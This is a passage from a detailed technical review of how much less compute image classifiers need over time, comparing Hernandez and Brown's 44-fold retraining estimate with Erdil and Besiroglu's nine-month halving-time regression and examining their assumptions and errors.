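Two of the networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach its accuracy. VGG-11, the 11-layer member of the VGG family, took 12 epochs instead of 90, but each image required ten times as many operations, so it used 38% more compute in total. Wide ResNet-50, a ResNet with extra channels, needed only seven epochs but still used 16% more compute than AlexNet. Both become far more accurate than AlexNet if training continues. Hernandez and Brown compared the full learning curves of VGG-11 and AlexNet and found that VGG-11 needed more compute at every level of accuracy AlexNet could reach.

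SqueezeNet, by contrast, uses little compute per image, but its final accuracy in these runs was 80.6%, just above the target, so it took 53 epochs to reach the target. Training to a modest accuracy seems to take the least compute when the network is somewhat better than the target requires but not much larger.

The ResNets, which many researchers adopted as standard after 2015, cut the compute only two- or threefold. Every record after GoogLeNet came from a network designed to reduce the operations per image. The 44-fold figure therefore describes the best method available at each date, and someone who used the most popular network of the day would have gained much less.

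### From 44-fold to a halving time

OpenAI dates AlexNet to 1 June 2012 and EfficientNet to 28 May 2019. Over those 84 months, a 44-fold gain means a halving every 15.4 months, slightly less than the 16 that Hernandez and Brown state without showing the calculation. A straight line fitted to all six record-holders, with the factors on a logarithmic scale, gives 15.8 months, so the 16 may come from a fit of this kind. (One table in the study gives the period as six years, which would imply 13 months and is probably a slip.)

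The June date for AlexNet is a little early, since the contest that made it famous took place that autumn. Measuring from October shortens the halving time to 14.6 months.

Progress between the two end points was uneven. Efficiency rose 2.6-fold in the 31 months between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, and then ShuffleNet nearly doubled MobileNet's efficiency within eleven weeks. The long-run rate was steadier. If the study had ended at GoogLeNet, the same end-point calculation would have given a doubling time of 13 months, compared with 17 at MobileNet, 14 at the first ShuffleNet and 16 at the second. The gap from 2014 to 2017 may also be partly due to which networks were sampled, because an efficient design from 2015 or 2016 that nobody retrained would leave such a gap.

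Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by 25, the efficiency factor as of 2018, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". This is how much more computation 2012 methods would have needed to match the abilities of the largest systems of 2018 using only larger networks and more training data. This part of the paper is more speculative, as they acknowledge, because the 25 comes from small image classifiers, while the largest runs of 2018 trained systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games. Hernandez and Brown think the 25 is more likely too low than too high, partly because the few figures they had for translation and games showed faster gains.

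### What could make the figure too high or too low

The learning-rate schedule affected the measurements more than any other factor. At first, Hernandez and Brown trained all the networks with sudden tenfold drops in the learning rate, and many reached AlexNet's accuracy in epoch 31, immediately after the first drop. A high learning rate makes the weights fluctuate, and accuracy rises sharply when the fluctuations shrink. The number of epochs needed therefore depended largely on when the first drop came. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the final accuracy.

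The training schedule has a large effect on ResNet-50's result. At 31 epochs, ResNet-50 would have needed 1.7 times as much compute as AlexNet, but in the published figures it took eight epochs and needed less than half as much as AlexNet. Only AlexNet kept the stepped schedule, so some of the newer networks' apparent advantage could come from the smoother schedule. The 44-fold estimate would then be too high as a measure of gains from network design. This matters less if the estimate is used to measure gains from better methods in general, since a better schedule is also an improvement in method.

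AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, two epochs after its second learning-rate drop, and the remaining 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. Those epochs used nearly a third of the baseline's compute, and they are in the baseline only because AlexNet's makers trained for about 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if the run had ended at epoch 62, the efficiency factor would have been 30 instead of 44, and the halving time would be about 17 months. Any comparison that starts from the end of someone else's run has this weakness. Hernandez and Brown mention it in a footnote and say they saw no simple way around it.

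The 44-fold estimate is sensitive to EfficientNet-B0's epoch count, because the network needed only four epochs to match AlexNet's accuracy. With five epochs the factor would be 36, and with three it would be 59. If the learning curve has one point per epoch, the network could have reached that accuracy at any time during the fourth epoch, so 44 would be the low end of a range. However, EfficientNet-B0 was the only network with a warm-up adjusted for a short run, and its designers' training recipe may have suited it better than the common recipe suited the other networks. The 1.8-fold step from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-B0 is therefore the least certain in the series.

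The common recipe seems not to have suited all the other networks. The retrained ShuffleNet reached 64.6% top-1 accuracy, three points below its published figure, and the retrained MobileNetV2 reached 68.5%, 3.5 points below. MobileNet slightly exceeded its published figure. A network that finishes below the accuracy it can reach probably also learned more slowly during training, and to that extent the factors for ShuffleNet and MobileNetV2 are too low.

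Hernandez and Brown give another reason why the 44-fold estimate might be too low. They trained a modern copy of AlexNet, which they understood to have a better method of choosing the random starting weights than the 2012 original. Good starting weights speed up learning, so the original would have needed more compute, making EfficientNet's gain larger.

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations from their own data because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and because a re-implementation can benefit from later improvements in software. Much of this concern doesn't apply to the 44-fold figure, because faster software libraries don't change a count of operations. But better default settings, such as those for the starting weights, do affect the figure.

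#### Schedules fitted to short runs

Designers tune their networks for the highest final accuracy, so only AlexNet was tuned to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown count this as another reason to think the 44-fold estimate is too low, although the simple shape of their smoothed learning curves suggested to them that settings chosen for the end of a run also work fairly well early on. Two other studies trained some of the same networks with schedules designed for a handful of epochs, so their results can be used to check this.

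In *Budgeted Training*, Li, Yumer and Ramanan (2019) studied how accurate a network can become when the number of training steps is fixed in advance. They proposed lowering the learning rate linearly so that it reaches zero at the final step. With this schedule, ResNet-18 reached 57.3% top-1 accuracy in five epochs, compared with 51.9% for a stepped schedule compressed into the same five epochs.

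The ResNet-18 result is a top-1 accuracy of 57.3%, whereas the AlexNet threshold is a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) lists a single AlexNet, evaluated on one crop of each image, at 56% top-1. SqueezeNet's original paper reports 57.5% top-1 and 80.3% top-5. The ResNet-18 has therefore almost certainly passed the threshold. It did so in a third of the 15 epochs that Hernandez and Brown recorded, which raises its efficiency factor from 2.7 to about 8.

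ResNet-50's factor also improves. *One Pass ImageNet* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study of learning from data that arrives only once, included some ordinary short runs for comparison, with a learning rate that fell to its minimum by the last epoch. In these runs, ResNet-50 reached 59.0% top-1 in four epochs, half of the eight in the retraining study, which doubles its factor from 2.2 to 4.5. Two epochs were too few and gave only 46.1%.

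For these two networks, the bias is a factor of two or three, larger than the remark about simple learning curves would suggest. The 44-fold estimate shouldn't necessarily be multiplied by that factor, because EfficientNet-B0 already needed only four epochs and had less to gain. AlexNet might also reach 79.1% sooner on a better schedule. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear learning-rate decay helped CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on downsized ImageNet images. A fair test would tune the schedule for each network, including AlexNet, and neither study did that.

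#### Costs and gains outside the final run

The comparison leaves out the compute spent on designing the networks. Including the automated search behind EfficientNet-B0 would lower the 44-fold estimate, possibly by a lot for anyone who trained the finished network only once. If thousands of people train it, each user's share of the search compute is very small. Hernandez and Brown also note that some newer methods let a network train well under a much wider range of settings, so its designers waste fewer runs. Counting that saving would raise the estimate. Nobody has quantified either effect for these networks.

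Hernandez and Brown consider their measure's most serious omission to be the progress AlexNet itself made. The measure starts from the compute AlexNet used and leaves out the ideas that made its accuracy reachable in 2012. The classifiers of 2011 might have needed an enormous amount of computation to match it, if they could have matched it at all. As an illustration, Hernandez and Brown suggest that enlarging DQN, an early program that learned to play video games, until it equalled AlphaGo at the board game Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more. They therefore suspect that the 44-fold estimate strongly understates progress in image classification. The argument is plausible, but the thousandfold figure is a guess and there is no matching experiment for images.

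Most of these corrections are within a factor of two or three, and some would raise the estimate while others would lower it. They affect the halving time less than the factor itself. If the true factor were 22, the halving time would be 19 months, and if it were 88, it would be 13. The finding that the compute required halves roughly every year to year and a half is therefore more reliable than the number 44, which many later discussions of AI progress quote on its own.

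### The cost of running a trained network

Hernandez and Brown made two quick comparisons of inference, which means running a network after training. Five years after AlexNet, a ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image, a halving about every 15 months. This must have been a slimmer ShuffleNet than the one in the training table, which uses 0.14 billion multiply-adds, only 5.5 times fewer than AlexNet. Three and a half years after ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 matched its accuracy with a tenth of the operations, a halving every 13 months.

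"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" tentatively concludes that training and inference efficiency might improve at similar rates. In July 2017, the ShuffleNet family needed 18 times less compute than AlexNet to run and 21 times less to train. But the conclusion rests on only two comparisons, which may not hold for other networks. GoogLeNet, for example, took less compute than AlexNet to train but more to run.

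Later figures also show efficiency gains in inference. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* describes a recurring pattern in which a new network sets an accuracy record using a great deal of computation per image, and within a couple of years another network reaches similar accuracy with far fewer operations. It also compares networks that need about as much computation as AlexNet. One of these, EfficientNet-B1, had reached a top-1 accuracy of 79.1% by 2019, coincidentally the same number as AlexNet's top-5 accuracy. *EfficientHRNet* (2020), a study of networks that locate human bodies in pictures, includes a scaled-down EfficientNet that uses only 0.05 billion multiply-adds per image. It reached 65.6% top-1, more than nine points above AlexNet, with about a fifteenth of the operations.

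### The public tracker and attempts after 2019

OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would keep a public list of efficiency records. It expected that better results already existed and asked researchers to submit them. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) went online that April. To enter, researchers had to add a line to the table and supply the supporting calculations. Entries for the image records could use only ImageNet as training data, including automatically altered versions of its photographs.

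The list has no entry later than EfficientNet. It was last changed on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after it opened, and a copy from June 2025 still has the original six networks at the AlexNet level. The folder for supporting calculations contains only a placeholder.

This probably reflects interest in the target more than the state of the technique. A similar record for language models has been broken often. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 in a public contest to train a small language model to a set level in the shortest running time. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That target still interests contestants, whereas by 2020 AlexNet's accuracy was long out of date and few researchers had reason to stop a training run when they reached it.

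No run published up to 2026 seems to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy with fewer than EfficientNet-B0's 6.0 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. Work on efficient training has mostly aimed for higher accuracy. *EfficientTrain++* (2024), for instance, tests its method for more efficient training on runs of 100 epochs or more, with networks that reach about 80% top-1 accuracy. Its results don't show how much compute the same networks would need to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

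A closer attempt is *ffcv ImageNet Training* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2022), a set of fast training programs. Its shortest ResNet-18 run takes 16 epochs and 35 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card, and reaches 86.8% top-5 accuracy. The run uses images 160 pixels on a side for the first three quarters of training and 192 for the rest, which cuts the average operations per image to about 57% of those needed at the usual 224 pixels. It still takes roughly 59 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds, ten times as many as EfficientNet-B0 needed, though its accuracy is nearly eight points above the target. Even a five-epoch run with these image sizes, if that were enough to reach the target, would take three times as much compute as EfficientNet-B0.

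Smaller networks have a better chance of beating the 2019 record. ShuffleNet v2 took 20 epochs to reach AlexNet's accuracy in the retraining study, under a schedule meant for 90. If a fitted schedule halved that, as it did for ResNet-50, training would take 5.4 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds and this 2018 network would narrowly beat the record. The shrunken network in *EfficientHRNet* needs even less compute per image and would take the record if it passed 79.1% top-5 within about 31 epochs, but its published accuracy is for a run of 200.

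## Statistical estimates from published results and the nine-month halving time

Retraining networks is slow, and Hernandez and Brown did it for only fifteen networks and one target accuracy. Researchers have published ImageNet results for many more networks, often with enough detail to work out how much compute each one took. Erdil and Besiroglu used 124 such results to estimate how accuracy depends on compute, the number of training images and the date, which they used as a proxy for better methods. They concluded that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months.

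### The published results

The data grew out of a survey in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, which originally aimed to find how strongly progress in AI depended on computing power. They searched an online archive of preprints for papers on image classification and several other tasks, and extracted the accuracy, operation counts and hardware by hand. For ImageNet they found 127 papers describing 166 networks, but only 62 of the networks came with enough information to calculate the computation. If a paper gave only the number of weights, they predicted the operations from that, which is a rough method because a network with few weights, such as SqueezeNet, can still need a lot of arithmetic.

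Thompson and colleagues found that, among the 51 networks in their main analysis, a tenfold increase in operations per image was associated with an error rate about 22% lower. Computation alone explained 43% of the variation in error rates, and adding the year of publication as a check raised this to 55%. With both included, this simple model implied that three years of better methods reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in computation, so the computation needed to reach a given error rate halved about every 11 months. This figure covers only operations per image, so it excludes any change in the number of epochs. Thompson and colleagues were also unsure what the trend meant, since it might apply mainly to networks below the best accuracy of their day, or better methods might themselves require more computing power to develop.

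Erdil and Besiroglu extended this dataset and switched to the compute for the whole training run. Few papers report that figure, so they calculated it from the network's design, the number of images and the number of epochs, using the same formula as for AlexNet. Their appendix describes a second method, which multiplies the training time by the hardware's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved. When they didn't know the share, they often assumed 30%. That is the bottom of the range in Epoch AI's experiments, so such an estimate could be too low by a factor of 2.5.

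They took at most three of the top networks from any paper and excluded re-implementations of older networks. They also excluded networks found by architecture search, because they expected the accuracy of such networks to respond differently to extra compute. This excludes EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold estimate, but doesn't explain why their rate is faster. The retraining study gives a halving time of about 16 months with or without EfficientNet, and leaving out an unusually efficient design should, if anything, make progress look slower.

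### A formula with a yearly drift

The model treats accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for compute and one for data:

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C stands for the effective compute budget and D for the effective data budget, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

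D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × ln(images)

Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and images in multiples of 1.28 million, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The terms with the year represent the yearly drift, which raises the predicted accuracy of a later network even if it uses no more compute or images than an earlier one.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
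|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | AlexNet's starting level, compute | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| a₁ | yearly drift in effective compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| a₂ | effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| b₀ | AlexNet's starting level, data | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| b₁ | yearly drift in effective data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| b₂ | effect of more images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

(The paper's table labels these as 95% intervals, but its text calls them 90% intervals.)

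For AlexNet, the formula gives a predicted accuracy of σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%. Because the two factors are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits the predicted accuracy. With 2012 methods and ImageNet's 1.28 million images, even unlimited compute couldn't raise it above 86%.

When accuracy is high, the error is approximately the sum of a compute part and a data part:

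error ≈ e^−C + e^−D

Each part falls as a power of either compute or the number of images, as in the scaling laws found for language models. Ten times as much compute shrinks the compute part by about 30%, while one year of better methods shrinks it by about 15%.

### From the coefficients to nine months

Doubling the compute adds a₂ × ln 2, or about 0.107, to C. Each year of better methods adds 0.159. The halving time is how long better methods take to add as much as a doubling of compute does:

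halving time = ln 2 × a₂ ÷ a₁ = 0.693 × 0.154 ÷ 0.159 ≈ 0.67 years ≈ 8 months

The published halving time of 8.95 months is an average from a bootstrap. This method draws many random datasets from the original results and fits the model to each to measure how much the estimate varies. The average is higher than eight months because some of the datasets gave very long halving times. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

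Over seven years, the two ends of that interval amount to a tenfold and a 13-million-fold reduction in compute. The 44-fold estimate lies within this range, so Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) call the two results consistent in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of their work. However, the 16-month figure falls just outside the narrower 80% interval in Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool that uses the vision estimate. That interval starts at 0.244 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 15 months.

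Erdil and Besiroglu also state that better methods expand the effective compute budget by "100.96%" each year. This figure is the ratio a₁ ÷ a₂, and both coefficients refer to the natural logarithm of compute, so it means that the logarithm grows by 1.0096 a year. Effective compute is therefore multiplied by e^1.0096 ≈ 2.7 each year, which gives a halving time of about eight months. Read as an ordinary percentage, the figure would mean that effective compute slightly more than doubles each year, for a halving time of 12 months instead of the reported nine.

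Later papers have adopted the logarithmic reading. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts the nine months to 0.92 a year in natural logarithms. Both rates equal a 2.5-fold gain per year.

The interval around the 100.96% runs from 24.60% to 215.18%, which converts to halving times of 4 to 34 months, compared with the published 4 to 25. The intervals for the coefficients came from only 100 random datasets, so the two or three most extreme ones determine each end of a 95% interval. This makes the upper limit of 25 months only approximate.

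### Shares of the improvement

Researchers can also split the improvement from one particular network to another into the shares due to better methods, more compute and more images. Each share depends on the order of the changes, because a change adds fewer percentage points when accuracy is already high. Shapley values, a game-theory technique for dividing a joint gain fairly, remove this dependence by averaging over all possible orders.

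The fitted formula predicts 60.7% accuracy for AlexNet and 75.1% for a hypothetical 2016 network that used the same images and ten times the compute, a gain of 14.4 points. How much of that gain is attributed to compute rather than to the later date depends on which is changed first. Changing the date first raises the prediction to 71.1%, and the extra compute then adds 4.0 points. Adding the compute first raises the prediction by 5.7 points, to 66.4%, and the later date adds the rest.

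| Order | Points from better methods | Points from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Date first | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Compute first | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Average | 9.5 | 4.9 |

Better methods get 9.5 of the 14.4 points, or 66%. When the number of images changes as well, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu did this for eleven pairs of well-known networks, of which three show the range:

| From | To | Better methods | Compute | Images |
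|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 and AlexNet were trained on the same images, so data doesn't explain any of the difference in the first row. ViT-H/14 is a large vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another, and BiT-L is a very large ResNet. Both were first trained on about 300 million images from outside ImageNet. *GATE* estimates that training ViT-H/14 took 4 × 10²¹ operations, about 8,500 times as many as AlexNet.

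The share credited to better methods is smaller in the later pairs, and Erdil and Besiroglu comment that algorithms mattered more in the early years. The share fell because later networks used much more compute and data, not because methods improved more slowly, since the model assumes that methods improve at the same rate every year.

The summary's overall split of about 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data likewise depends on which networks are compared. It roughly fits comparisons that start from AlexNet and end with the largest recent networks. In comparisons that start from ResNet-50, the algorithmic share is about a third. Nearly all of the algorithmic share comes through C, meaning that the improvements acted more like extra compute than extra images.

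As a check, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the division with accuracy on a log-odds scale, and the shares for algorithms moved by less than two percentage points. That shows the choice of scale matters little, but the check uses the same fitted coefficients and so can't reveal errors in them. (Their table also gives the reduction in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points. Its other rows imply 13.8.)

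### How firmly the data support the estimate

Later networks generally used more compute than earlier ones, so the effects of date and compute are hard to separate. The evidence for separating them comes mostly from exceptions, such as a late network that used little compute or an early one that used a lot. Attributing slightly more of the improvement to compute leaves less for the date, and both changes lengthen the estimated halving time. The results are also noisy. The accuracy of individual networks at about 75% typically differs from the model's prediction by about two percentage points, slightly more than the gain the model attributes to a year of better methods.

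Because the data did little to separate the effects of the inputs, Erdil and Besiroglu gave each coefficient a prior, a starting assumption that its value is near zero unless the data indicate otherwise. For the drifts and the effects of compute and images, the prior had a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09), about twice the size of the main estimates. They chose the variances by leaving out one network at a time and checking how well the model predicted it. Without priors, about 5% of the random datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of more images. The pull towards zero is fairly mild and partly cancels in the halving time, which is a ratio of two coefficients that both shrink. It cancels completely only if both shrink by the same proportion.

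The fitting also had more than one plausible solution. It selects the coefficients that make the published accuracies most probable, but the likelihood often had several peaks that were far apart and almost equally high. In 2% to 5% of the random datasets, depending on the version of the model, a different peak was highest. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the priors were enough to remove this behaviour, but in their appendix they still describe lopsided distributions with more than one peak and warn that the usual standard errors are unreliable. The wide bootstrap interval is a better guide to the uncertainty than the coefficients' standard errors.

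The constant rate is also an assumption. Estimating a separate efficiency level for each year would have shown whether progress sped up or slowed down, but most of the networks are from the later years, so the early estimates would have been little more than guesses. Erdil and Besiroglu say their result is not evidence that the rate was constant.

#### What the date stands for

The drift terms capture everything other than compute and the number of images that changed over time and affected accuracy. Much of this is better methods in the ordinary sense, including network designs, learning-rate schedules and ways of altering the training photographs. But the terms could also include better-chosen pretraining images, since the model accounts for the number of images but not their quality. They would also include longer searches for good settings, because the compute figure covers only the final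 run.

Errors in the compute estimates probably make progress look faster than it was. Noise weakens the apparent effect of compute, and because compute rises with the date, the fit attributes some of that effect to the date instead. This lowers a₂ and raises a₁, making the estimated halving time too short. The estimate could also be biased upward, because laboratories tend to spend the most compute on designs that already look promising, and the fit may then attribute to compute accuracy that came from the design.

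Erdil and Besiroglu's data understate the compute AlexNet needed to reach its listed accuracy. They list an accuracy of about 63%, which is the result for the contest entry that averaged seven networks, but their compute figure of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations covers the training of only one. The figure is therefore too low by a factor of at least seven, which makes later progress look slower. AlexNet is only one of 124 results, but it counts for more than most because there are so few early ones.

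The formula lets accuracy approach 100% as compute and the number of images increase, but ImageNet's wrong and ambiguous labels make the real ceiling lower. This matters little for networks at 70% or 80% accuracy, though it makes extrapolation to very high accuracies unreliable. The summary similarly warns that the model's curves for well-known networks may extend beyond the range where the model is valid.

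#### Methods that help only at large scale

The drift term adds the same amount to C whether a network uses AlexNet's compute or ten thousand times as much, but the benefit of some inventions depends on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between improvements that help at every scale and those that adapt a method to bigger computers. They give an example from Andrej Karpathy, who tried a miniature vision transformer with no more compute than a convolutional network from 1989 and found that it performed badly. This is one reason they preferred published results, in which each network appears at the scale its designers intended. The nine-month figure therefore describes gains at the scales people were using, which grew over the period, and may overstate what the same inventions would save in a run of AlexNet's size.

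Research on language models suggests that the effect can be very large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from the transformer, which replaced an older type of network, and from a better balance between network size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute as the training run gets larger. Tadepalli calculates from this work that of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If so, steadily growing compute budgets may explain most of a trend that looks like steady invention.

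No comparable experiment exists for the vision dataset. The convolutional networks in the retraining study showed large savings at AlexNet's scale, so the language result can't fully apply to vision. But that result and the doubts of Thompson and colleagues are good reasons not to treat the halving time as a forecast of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Researchers try most new ideas in small runs first, so invention wouldn't necessarily stop at once. The regression can't be used to tell whether it would, because its data contain no period in which compute didn't grow.

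### Nine months and sixteen months compared

The two estimates answer slightly different questions with different kinds of evidence.

| | Hernandez and Brown | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 15 retrained networks, plus designers' figures for EfficientNet-B0 | 124 published results |
| Accuracy | 79.1% top-5 | top-1, at any level |
| Training images | ImageNet only | ImageNet, in some cases after larger datasets |
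| Training recipe | nearly the same for most networks | each paper's own |
| Compute counted | up to the epoch that reaches the target | the whole run |
| Networks compared | the most efficient at each date | all in the dataset |
| Halving time | 16 months | 9 months (4 to 25) |

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons for their faster rate. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Extra compute can bring an old design up to a low accuracy but perhaps never to a high one, so a harder target makes better methods look more valuable. The general point is sound, but it accounts for little of this particular gap, because their own model gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60%, which is close to AlexNet's level. (They state the target in the retraining study as 36.7% top-1 accuracy. That is actually the error rate of the seven-network contest entry.)

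The second reason Erdil and Besiroglu give is that a modern copy of AlexNet benefits from NVIDIA's libraries for graphics cards, which have become much faster since 2012, and that this hides part of the progress. Faster libraries don't change the operation counts that Hernandez and Brown used, though the argument would be a good objection to a study that measured training time.

The argument doesn't fit their own data either, since they too calculated compute mainly from the network's design and the number of epochs. Faster software could affect their estimate only through the runs whose compute they inferred from training time. If a better library raised such a run from 30% to 60% of peak speed and they still assumed 30%, they would record half the true number of operations, and the software gain would look like a better algorithm. Their main text describes all the estimates as coming from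 designs, dataset sizes and epochs, so runs inferred from training time are probably a minority.

Differences in training recipes are a more plausible cause. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks in nearly the same way, so their result mainly reflects network design. In the published results, each new network also benefited from what its designers had learned about training. The drift therefore includes training improvements that the 44-fold figure mostly leaves out.

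The retraining study counted the compute for all 90 epochs of AlexNet's training. This doesn't help explain the gap between its 16-month halving time and the nine-month estimate, because correcting it would make the 16 months slightly longer.

There may also be no real difference to explain. The bootstrap interval easily includes 16 months, and flaws in the compute data could account for a good part of the gap. The retraining study measures a narrower quantity much more precisely. The regression covers more networks and a wider range of accuracies, but its central figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

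### Later estimates

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tested the same method more thoroughly on language models. The study collected usable results for 231 models and chose among about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

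Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changes over time, which would allow for inventions that help mainly in large runs. These predicted the left-out results almost as well as the preferred version, so even the larger dataset wasn't enough to clearly distinguish the two kinds of progress. The halving time they estimated is close to the nine months for vision. This is mildly reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because an overlapping team used much the same method and any bias in it could affect both figures.

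Nobody seems to have re-estimated the rate for vision between 2024 and 2026, and recent work still relies on the 2022 figure. Tadepalli uses it in a study of whether better software alone could keep AI research accelerating, with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. One condition is that each doubling of research effort must more than double efficiency. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth, in which the vision figure counts for a sixth, and divides it by the growth in research staff to get 1.07, just above the required value of 1.

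Replacing the nine-month vision estimate with the 16-month one would lower the result to 0.99. Tadepalli cautions that the uncertainties are far larger than this difference, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also finds that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration than all the other inputs combined.

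## How the estimate changes with the accuracy target

An efficiency factor compares two methods at a single accuracy. The 44-fold figure is for a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, and a different target could give a different figure for the same networks. On a log-log plot of error against training compute, the horizontal distance between the two methods' curves gives the factor. The factor is the same at every accuracy only if the curves are parallel.

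### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method's error falls with training compute as

old error = 0.40 × c^−0.10

where c is the compute in multiples of what the old method needs to reach 40% error. A new method has a 44-fold head start and also gains more from extra compute:

new error = 0.40 × (44c)^−0.15

At 40% error the old method needs 1 unit of compute and the new one 1/44, so the factor is 44. To halve the error, the old method needs 2^(1/0.10) = 1,024 units. The new method needs 2^(1/0.15) ≈ 102 times its earlier amount, or about 2.3 units, which makes the factor about 440. For any target,

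factor = 44 × (0.40 ÷ target error)^(1/0.10 − 1/0.15)

| Target error | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Efficiency factor | Halving time if seven years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.005 | 21 | 19 months |
| 40% | 1 | 0.023 | 44 | 15 months |
| 30% | 18 | 0.15 | 115 | 12 months |
| 20% | 1,024 | 2.3 | 440 | 10 months |
| 10% | 1,050,000 | 235 | 4,500 | 7 months |

Every row compares the same two methods. If their exponents were equal, the factor would be 44 at every accuracy target, and if the new method had the smaller exponent, the factor would shrink as the target got harder and eventually drop below 1.

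The old method's error may also level off. If its formula is changed to 0.25 + 0.15 × c^−0.10, the error is still 40% at 1 unit of compute, but it always stays above 25%. For a target of 26%, the old method needs about 580 billion units, and the factor is over a trillion. For a target of 20%, no amount of compute is enough, so no factor exists.

### The estimate at ResNet-50's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown were concerned that their rate might depend heavily on the accuracy target, so they made a second, "shallow" comparison at 92.9% top-5, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. They report that EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from B0, reached this accuracy with a tenth of ResNet-50's compute, which means the compute needed halved every 17 months. They were somewhat reassured that this was close to the 16 months they found at AlexNet's accuracy.

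The published numbers behind this result don't agree with one another. OpenAI's public list of records gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-B1. That is a ratio of 23, although the same table prints the factor as 10. The 0.75 seems to leave out the factor of three that accounts for the backward pass. EfficientNet-B1 took 71 epochs, and its designers count 0.70 billion multiply-adds per image, so the forward passes alone come to

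71 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 0.70 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds ≈ 0.74 teraflop/s-days.

If 0.75 did include the backward passes, B1 would need only 0.24 billion multiply-adds per image, fewer than the smaller B0. ResNet-50's figure does include them, since 90 epochs at 3.86 billion multiply-adds per image come to 15.4 teraflop/s-days with the factor of three and 5.1 without it. When both networks are counted the same way, the three cancels:

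(90 × 3.86) ÷ (71 × 0.70) = 347 ÷ 50 ≈ 7

The list also misdates ResNet-50, placing it in January 2015 when the paper appeared in December of that year. Several of the list's entries for translation systems have the same error, with January in place of the true month. EfficientNet was published in May 2019, just under 42 months after the ResNet paper, which is less than the four years that Hernandez and Brown state.

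| Efficiency factor | Halving time over four years | Halving time over 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| 23, from the listed compute | 10.7 months | 9.2 months |
| 10, as published | 14.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 7, recomputed | 17.1 months | 14.8 months |

The published halving time of 17 months fits a sevenfold gain over four years, so the tenfold figure may be the misprint. These calculations use only published numbers, and OpenAI has not issued a correction. With both the factor and the date corrected, the halving time is about 15 months, almost the same as the 15.4 months at AlexNet's accuracy. The halving time therefore still seems to change little with the accuracy target, although this comparison relies on a single pair of networks.

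However, the two halving times cover different periods. Between December 2015 and May 2019, the lowest compute used to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell tenfold, from 61.4 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds with GoogLeNet to 6.0 × 10¹⁵ with EfficientNet-B0, or a halving every 12 months. Over that same period, progress was slightly slower for the harder target than for the easier one.

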